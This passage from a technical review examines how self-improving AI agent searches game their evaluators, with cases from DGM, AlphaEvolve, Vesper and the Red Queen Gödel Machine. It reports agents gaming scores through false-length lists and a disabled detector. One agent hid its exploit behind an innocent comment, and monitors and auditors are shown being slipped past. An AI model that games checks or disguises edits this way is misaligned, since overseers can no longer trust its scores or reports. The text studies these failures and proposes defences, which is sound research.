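Evolutionary searches exploited faulty evaluators long before language models wrote the edits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved an electronic circuit meant to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, which would normally set the rhythm. Their score rewarded output of any kind, the right frequency and a steady rhythm, all measured over two-millisecond samples.

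The search found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that used the tracks of its circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the short samples to score well. Trial and error produced this result without anything in the search understanding radio or the scoring formula.

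Random mutation could also have produced the first compression exploit, which required deleting only five characters. It would be much less likely to produce the list with a false length, which takes several pieces of valid code that work together. A single piece would probably bring no benefit. Suppose an exploit needs three changes that are useless on their own, and a random edit has a 1 in 50 chance of making each. Three successive edits would then make them in the right order about once in 125,000 attempts. A language model can write all three in one edit, partly because its training data contains many examples of Python objects that define their own length.

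If the evaluator's code is visible, a language model can also read it and work out what it fails to check. Zhang and colleagues saw more frequent hacking when the checking functions were visible, which fits this explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because they don't say how many runs they compared or whether the agents' reasoning mentioned the functions. Hiding the evaluator removes only some of the information about its checks, since a model can still learn from instructions, error messages and logs of failed attempts.

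Exploits written by a language model may also be harder to spot. Random mutation tends to leave strange code that a reviewer would question, whereas agent 114's edit looked like routine maintenance and included a comment giving an innocent reason for it. A reviewer who didn't know about the detector could easily have approved it.

A model that follows instructions well should also avoid some exploits. Poudel and colleagues recommend models that reason before they edit, which they expect to be more likely to respect boundaries that the software doesn't enforce. They didn't test this, and a model that reasons better may also find more complicated exploits.

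Dharna and colleagues argue that large modern models can "supercharge" the older ways searches go wrong. The examples here make that plausible, but their 26 anecdotes can't show that gaming has become more frequent, because they chose the anecdotes for being surprising. A direct test would be to give random mutation and a language model the same flawed evaluator, then count the exploits each finds in the same number of edits.

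### How often searches game their scores

Reports of gaming rarely give the total number of cases examined. Poudel and colleagues come closest, reporting that an exploit reached the top in two of four shorter runs. Only one of their three longer runs finished, and an exploit reached the top in that one too. These figures show that a search can readily exploit a missing check, but not how many evaluators are missing one. The best figure for that is still from Oved and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in three of five scorers.

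*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes reward hacking as frequent but gives no count, although the researchers kept the configurations and candidate programs from all 2,300 experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe one hacked agent from 150 iterations in the DGM's hallucination experiment, but they don't say how many of the others they inspected, so one in 150 is not an estimate of the rate.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measures the rates of a related problem in personal-assistant agents that change their own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The failures it counts are harmful side effects of changes that made an agent more useful on earlier tasks, not tricks to raise a score. The study also has no archive and no selection of parents.

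For example, an agent may learn to gather details from email, calendars and medical records because that helps its user prepare for an appointment. It may then reveal the same details to an employer who has no need for them. Das and colleagues gave agents a series of tasks that encouraged such habits, stopped any further self-modification and tested them in new situations. An unmodified agent with the same language model took the same tests. The results cover three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna:

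| Safety failures | Self-modified agents | Unmodified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final set of 720 tests | 316 (43.9%) | 0 |
| All 3,435 candidate tasks | 1,105 (32.2%) | 833 (24.3%) |

The first row greatly exaggerates the difference. To find failures, Das and colleagues revised each test up to five times, looking for versions that the self-modified agent failed and the unmodified one passed. The zero is largely a result of that selection. The second row includes the versions they didn't keep and shows a gap of 8 points. Even that is probably larger than the gap in ordinary use, because the revisions were meant to widen it. Das and colleagues caution that the failures they found may not be representative.

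The self-modified agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks and the unmodified ones 35.7%, so a search that selected for completed tasks would have favoured the agents with more safety failures. Failures were most frequent after changes to tools (55.8% of tests), followed by changes to instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). One changed tool hid sensitive information only on request, when it should have done so by default.

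Harm from tools was also harder to detect. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and tested it with Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. A tool's code can cause harm that never appears in the reasoning.

The published cases of gaming are probably a skewed sample. The compression exploit attracted attention because its score of 95.6 was almost identical to the uncompressed score. An exploit worth only five points might have passed for ordinary progress and gone unreported. Researchers may also be more likely to write about strange or amusing exploits than dull ones, which would make the known cases look more ingenious than usual.

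Anyone who reports that a search produced no gaming also needs to state how many agents were inspected. If a researcher examines 20 randomly chosen agents from a large archive and finds no cheating, as many as 14% of the agents in the archive could still be cheating, at the 95% confidence level, even if the researcher would recognise every exploit. A random sample of 20 from an archive of 150 would have only a 13% chance of including a particular agent, such as agent 114.

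## Safeguards for the evaluator and the archive

A spot check after a search can easily miss a single cheating agent, so researchers need to close as many loopholes as they can before the search starts and check high scorers before they become parents.

### Before the run

The evaluator should run where the agent can't read or edit it, and should measure results itself instead of trusting the agent's reports. For a coding agent, this means waiting until the agent finishes, copying out only its changes, and testing them on a fresh copy of the project in a separate environment. The DGM hid its checking functions, but agent 114 still defeated the detector because the agent's own code wrote the markers the detector relied on. A record of tool calls kept outside the scaffold would have let the detector compare the model's claims with the commands that ran.

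*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) uses this kind of separation in an experiment where agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. A fixed program trains the robot with the agent's function but scores the trained robot with its own measure, so an agent gains nothing by writing a generous reward function.

An evaluator that accepts complicated objects from a candidate can be fooled even if its code is protected. AlphaEvolve could not modify the evaluation function, but a list with a false length still fooled the function. An evaluator can avoid this by accepting only plain data, such as numbers in a text file, and counting the items itself.

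Isolation needs little extra computing, but it withholds information that could help agents improve. The DGM's diagnosis step reads the hidden tests of failed tasks, which improves the diagnoses but risks leaking answers. Iacob and colleagues divide the tasks instead. The agent that makes the edits sees results only from training tasks. Parents are chosen using results from validation tasks, and the agent never sees those results. This division leaves fewer tasks for each purpose. The 113 tasks in DeepSWE, one of the programming benchmarks they used, were split into 28 for training, 57 for validation and 28 for the final test.

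The evaluator should also check that an output is a valid answer before scoring it. After finding the compression exploit, Poudel and colleagues required each program that selects individual tokens to return the exact number of positions required, all distinct and within the prompt. A program that breaks these rules counts as invalid rather than as a poor performer. For programs that keep whole chunks of tokens, the count depends on rounding, so the evaluator accepts whatever number the chunk selector returns. If the search can edit that selector, a program that keeps every chunk might pass again.

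Someone should look for loopholes in the complete set-up. In the AlphaEvolve study described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AI assistant drafted the evaluation function, a critique agent looked for known loopholes, and users tried the evaluator in a sandbox before starting a full run. But one user found that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code."

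A set of deliberately bad candidates helps to catch damage to the evaluator. It might include an agent that does nothing, one that edits the tests, and one that repeats each exploit found so far. Researchers can run the set after every change to the evaluator and confirm that every candidate fails. The set covers only the cheats that somebody has thought of.

### Auditing agents before they become parents

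Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, checks for gaming during the search. Coding agents write programs for a fixed problem, and the evaluator scores each one. Another agent then reads the program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags can't become parents.

The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens, and GPT-5.1-Codex-mini did all the auditing. In some runs, the agents could also look up the results of earlier attempts:

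| Model writing the programs | Programs without audit | Programs with audit | Share flagged | Best valid score without audit | Best valid score with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, with history | 742 | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no history | 452 | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, with history | 90 | 87 | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, no history | 110 | 101 | 0% | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |

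The program counts and flagged shares are averages of two runs, and the scores are the best from either run. The stronger model clearly produced exploits. Its highest recorded scores without an audit exceeded 10 billion, but the circles' total area limits the true sum to about 2.88.

The best valid scores in the Vesper paper don't support its conclusion that auditing improved the stronger model's results. They were the same with and without auditing in one comparison and lower with auditing in the other. In the runs without an audit, the researchers discarded scores above 3 only when reporting results, so exploits could still become parents. The search found high-scoring valid programs anyway, perhaps because Vesper divides programs among five islands and draws 30% of parents from the lower-scoring 80%.

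An automatic limit on possible scores would have caught the most extreme exploits with almost no extra work. An auditor is more useful against exploits with believable scores, but nobody independently checked the programs that Vesper's auditor passed or flagged, so its rates of missed exploits and false alarms are unknown. Auditing also reduced the number of programs from the stronger model by about a quarter. It should add proportionally less to the cost of a search like the original DGM, where testing one agent could cost $350.

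### What happens when the auditor misses one

Suppose an auditor catches 90% of exploits and wrongly rejects 5% of sound agents. If 10 of 100 candidates are gamed, the average result is:

| Candidates | Pass | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gamed | 1 | 9 |
| 90 sound | 85.5 | 4.5 |

The audit reduces the share of gamed agents among possible parents from 10% to about 1.2%. But a third of the agents it rejects are sound, and if only 1% of candidates were gamed, about 85% of the rejected agents would be sound. It's therefore better to set rejected agents aside for a second look than to delete them, especially since an auditor may find an unusual but promising agent suspicious.

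There is also a 65% chance that at least one of the ten exploits gets through, if the auditor's errors are independent. A missed exploit matters more in a search than in most quality control, where one defect in 86 would be a good result, because the missed agent can have children. Agent E in the earlier example received 73% of the draws under the DGM's rule as soon as it joined the archive, and its lineage received 92% once four children had inherited the exploit.

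Auditing E's four children helps only if the auditor can catch in them the exploit it missed in E. If it still had a 90% chance of catching each child, it would miss 0.4 of them on average. But the children have nearly the same code as E, so whatever hid the exploit in E will probably hide it in them too, and all four might pass.

If rejected children don't count in the DGM's penalty for having children, E keeps its full weight, and the search uses nearly three quarters of its draws to produce agents that it then rejects. A search should count those children against their parent. It should also audit the parent again whenever the auditor flags a child, because the exploit may have come from the parent.

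Using the auditor's verdict for selection also favors agents whose exploits the auditor misses. Suppose eight of the ten exploits are obvious and the auditor always catches them, while the other two are well disguised and it catches each half the time. It catches nine out of ten on average. But any exploit that survives is a disguised one, so if the disguise is inherited too, the auditor's success rate falls from 90% to 50% in the next generation, without any agent trying to deceive it. An agent that can read the auditor's explanations could also learn to avoid whatever the auditor flags.

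One remedy is to have a second auditor, preferably built on a different model, check a random sample of agents without affecting the search. Its verdicts serve the same purpose as the final tasks in a test protocol. If it starts finding exploits in agents that the first auditor passed, the search is probably selecting for agents that can get past the first auditor.

### Held-out gates and sudden jumps

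A search can also require agents to do well on a separate set of tasks before they enter the archive. Poudel and colleagues first try each program on a small sample of tasks. Programs that do well enough move on to a held-out sample, which provides 75% of their fitness. A requirement like this should keep out agents that hardcode features of the first set of tasks, provided the second set comes from different projects.

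Like any held-out test, a gate can't detect an exploit that works on every task, and it becomes less useful as the search adapts to the gate's tasks. ELITE avoids this adaptation by not using task scores for selection.

A sudden jump in score from parent to child is another reason to inspect the child. If the two are equally good and each is tested on 60 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 9 points. Inspecting every child that scores at least 18 points above its parent would then produce about one false alarm among the 41 working children of a run like the DGM's, and inspecting one extra agent takes little work.

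An alarm should lead to an inspection, not automatic rejection, because some jumps in score are real. One sound update in an ELITE run raised the score by nearly 22 points. Small exploits won't trigger the alarm, so researchers should also look for tasks that only one lineage can pass and for scores close to a known limit, as the compression exploit's score was.

### Changing the evaluator during the search

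If the evaluator stays fixed, agents have the whole search to find its weaknesses. Some tasks, such as writing a research paper, also have no good automatic test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves evaluators alongside the agents they judge.

Each entry in the archive contains task agents, evaluators and an agent that can edit both. For papers, the task agent is a writer and the evaluator a reviewer. The search uses HGM's sampling rules and proceeds in epochs:

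1. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer judges the papers of every writer.
2. The search also tests new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. Here these are accept or reject decisions on human-written papers.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best new reviewer replaces the frozen one if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher. The estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution.
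4. After a replacement, the search deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. The new reviewer judges the saved papers when the search next needs their scores.

Deleting the old scores ensures writers compete under the same reviewer. Results from ordinary tests and the anchor remain valid because no evolved reviewer influenced them. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, replacing the reviewer barely changed the ranking of agents, and replacements eventually stopped. Writers' scores from different epochs still aren't comparable, so the researchers picked the best writers within each epoch and compared them using a separate, fixed panel.

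The interval between possible replacements doubles each time, which limits how much old work has to be judged again. The total can't exceed twice the evaluation budget, or about 24,600 judgements in a run of 12,288 evaluations. Judging everything again after every evaluation could take about 75 million.

The anchor also gives a limited guarantee. If every estimate of accuracy on the anchor is within η of the true value, then

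```
accuracy of new evaluator ≥ accuracy of old evaluator - 2η
```

With 100 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a lucky result can still promote a worse reviewer.

### What the Red Queen Gödel Machine gained

The baseline, HGM-H, combines HGM's sampling with the editable improvement procedure from Hyperagents and keeps its evaluators fixed. Each system had one main run on each of these tasks:

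| Measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted, average of four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Proof score out of 7, average of three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming results, 23 against 21 of 28 tasks on DeepSWE and 119 against 116 of 166 on Polyglot, are too close to show an advantage. The higher proof score came from a search that used about four times as many tokens, while the agent from a shorter search scored 3.73, the same as the baseline.

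The difference in paper acceptance is much larger, and the two searches cost about the same. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system itself, but without it the average acceptance rates are still 42.0% and 25.7%. No human experts read the papers, so the writers may have become better at getting papers accepted by AI reviewers without producing better research.

The DeepSWE run also gives little evidence that the evolved reviewers helped choose better coding agents. The search used seven reviewers after the initial one. All but the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and the winning coding agent appeared before the last reviewer took over. Some of the gain may instead have come from shared code, since 83% of the accepted changes affected both coding and reviewing.

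A smaller experiment shows why a fixed evaluator is risky. A frozen reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although the human papers in the dataset had an acceptance rate of 50%. The reviewer could then no longer tell better writers from worse ones. Replacing reviewers only reduced the problem, and writers in those runs still had about 90% of their papers accepted by their own reviewers.

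Iacob and colleagues also used the epochs to change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In the robot experiment, they gradually added larger obstacles to a walking task and then tested the agents on jumping. All five searches produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without the obstacles. This result is encouraging, but five searches are too few to rule out chance.

### Can agent and evaluator share a mistake?

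In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots. The Red Queen system seems vulnerable to this, because the same language model powers the writers and reviewers and one edit can change both. A writer might learn to describe experiments confidently while the reviewer learns to score confident descriptions highly, so both would seem to improve even if the papers got worse.

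The anchor is the main defence, since neither writers nor reviewers can change its answers. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also evolves an evaluation metric alongside an agent's skills, and Iacob and colleagues cite its finding that known answers kept the metric reliable. But an anchor can reveal only errors that affect its own examples, and human-written papers may contain few of the tricks that an evolved writer discovers. For example, the most accurate reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times its rate for human-written ones.

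Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this bias by showing new reviewers the AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarding them for rejecting those papers:

```
reviewer score = 1/2 × share of good anchor papers accepted
               + 1/4 × share of bad anchor papers rejected
               + 1/4 × share of those AI-written papers rejected
```

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the best reviewer the system had found when selecting for accuracy alone. The similar acceptance rates don't prove that it judged AI-written papers correctly. The extra term treats every previously accepted AI paper as a mistake, including any that were good, and nobody knows what acceptance rate those papers deserved.

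DeepSWE allows a more direct check because its tests show which patches work. On 337 patches judged by both the last reviewer and an earlier one, the last reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the working patches, down from 89%. An evaluator can therefore improve on the anchor and still make many mistakes on new work. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor can let evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits how far they can improve. Evolving the reviewer also doesn't fix a loophole in the fixed scoring program.

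### After finding an exploit

Once researchers find an exploit, they should stop the search and save the archive before changing anything. They can then trace the ancestors of the agent that used it to find the edit that introduced the exploit. If the exploit stayed in the lineage once it appeared, they can test an ancestor halfway back and keep halving the remaining range. Five tests are enough for a lineage with 16 ancestors.

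Every descendant of the first agent that gamed the score may have inherited the exploit. In systems that share experience or merge code, such as GEA, MGM and ELITE, the exploit may also have spread to other lineages. The same language model may also have generated it independently in an unrelated lineage. Researchers therefore need to search the whole archive for the exploit, as well as checking the first agent's descendants.

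Researchers should repair the evaluator before rescoring any agents, and add the exploit to the set of bad candidates that the evaluator must reject. For ordinary programming tasks, they can then correct scores by running the repaired tests on saved patches, without new language model fees. Agent 114, however, would have to repeat its tasks, because its logs lack the markers the detector needs.

Removing all the descendants is simpler, but it discards any real improvements they made. Rescoring preserves those improvements, but the agents still contain the exploit, and a slightly different loophole might let it work again. A reasonable compromise is to remove the exploit from the most useful descendants, test them again and delete the rest. The search must also recalculate anything that used the false scores, including HGM's lineage totals and the moving midpoint in Hyperagents.

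The search can then resume from the unaffected branches and the last ancestor without the known exploit, though that ancestor may contain others. This requires a complete record of each agent's code, parents, task results and evaluator version. The Red Queen system labels each score with the evolved evaluators that influenced it, and a similar label would show which scores a repair affects.

Finding exploits late is expensive. The original DGM run cost about $275 per iteration. If an exploit had appeared at iteration 20 and gone unnoticed until iteration 60, and its lineage had received 90% of the 40 draws in between, about $9,900 would have been spent on that lineage.

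### Adding safety to fitness

The measures above protect the score, but an agent with a genuine score may still behave unsafely. One response is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour:

```
fitness = share of tasks solved - λ × share of tasks with a violation
```

The number λ determines how much weight safety has against task performance in the search. Suppose an agent stops asking for confirmation before deleting files. It then solves 6 percentage points more tasks but commits a violation on 2% of all tasks. With λ = 1, its fitness still rises by 4 points. The change lowers fitness only if λ is above 3.

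Rejecting every agent that commits a violation avoids this trade, but only for violations that the tests reveal. An agent that commits a violation in 1% of cases has a 55% chance of completing 60 tests without one, and a 5% chance of completing 300. A search that creates many agents will produce some that pass by luck.

Agents can also game a safety measure, as agent 114 did when it disabled the detector for invented tool use. Safety tests therefore need the same isolation, audits and held-out cases as any other part of the score.

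### Sandboxes and human review

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's experiments in sandboxes, with human oversight and a traceable record of modifications. They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agents' control, which prevents the problems that arise when agents can edit that rule.

A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, and it can also limit the agent's resources. Iacob and colleagues, for instance, gave each DeepSWE task two processors, 8 GB of memory and at most three hours. These limits reduce the damage a faulty agent can do, but they don't ensure that its score is valid. A sandbox also can't prevent harm through a service the agent is meant to use, such as the servers that AlphaEvolve's overlong prompts crashed.

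Human review can catch problems that no automatic test covers, and it is practical for a search with about 80 agents. AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs, so people can read only a small sample. Reviewers can also approve a harmful edit that looks like routine maintenance, as agent 114's edit did.

Sandboxing and code review do not fix a benchmark that rewards the wrong skill or change how the underlying language model tends to behave. The sandbox's limits also stop applying when someone uses the winning agent elsewhere, so the agent needs its own permissions and monitoring there.
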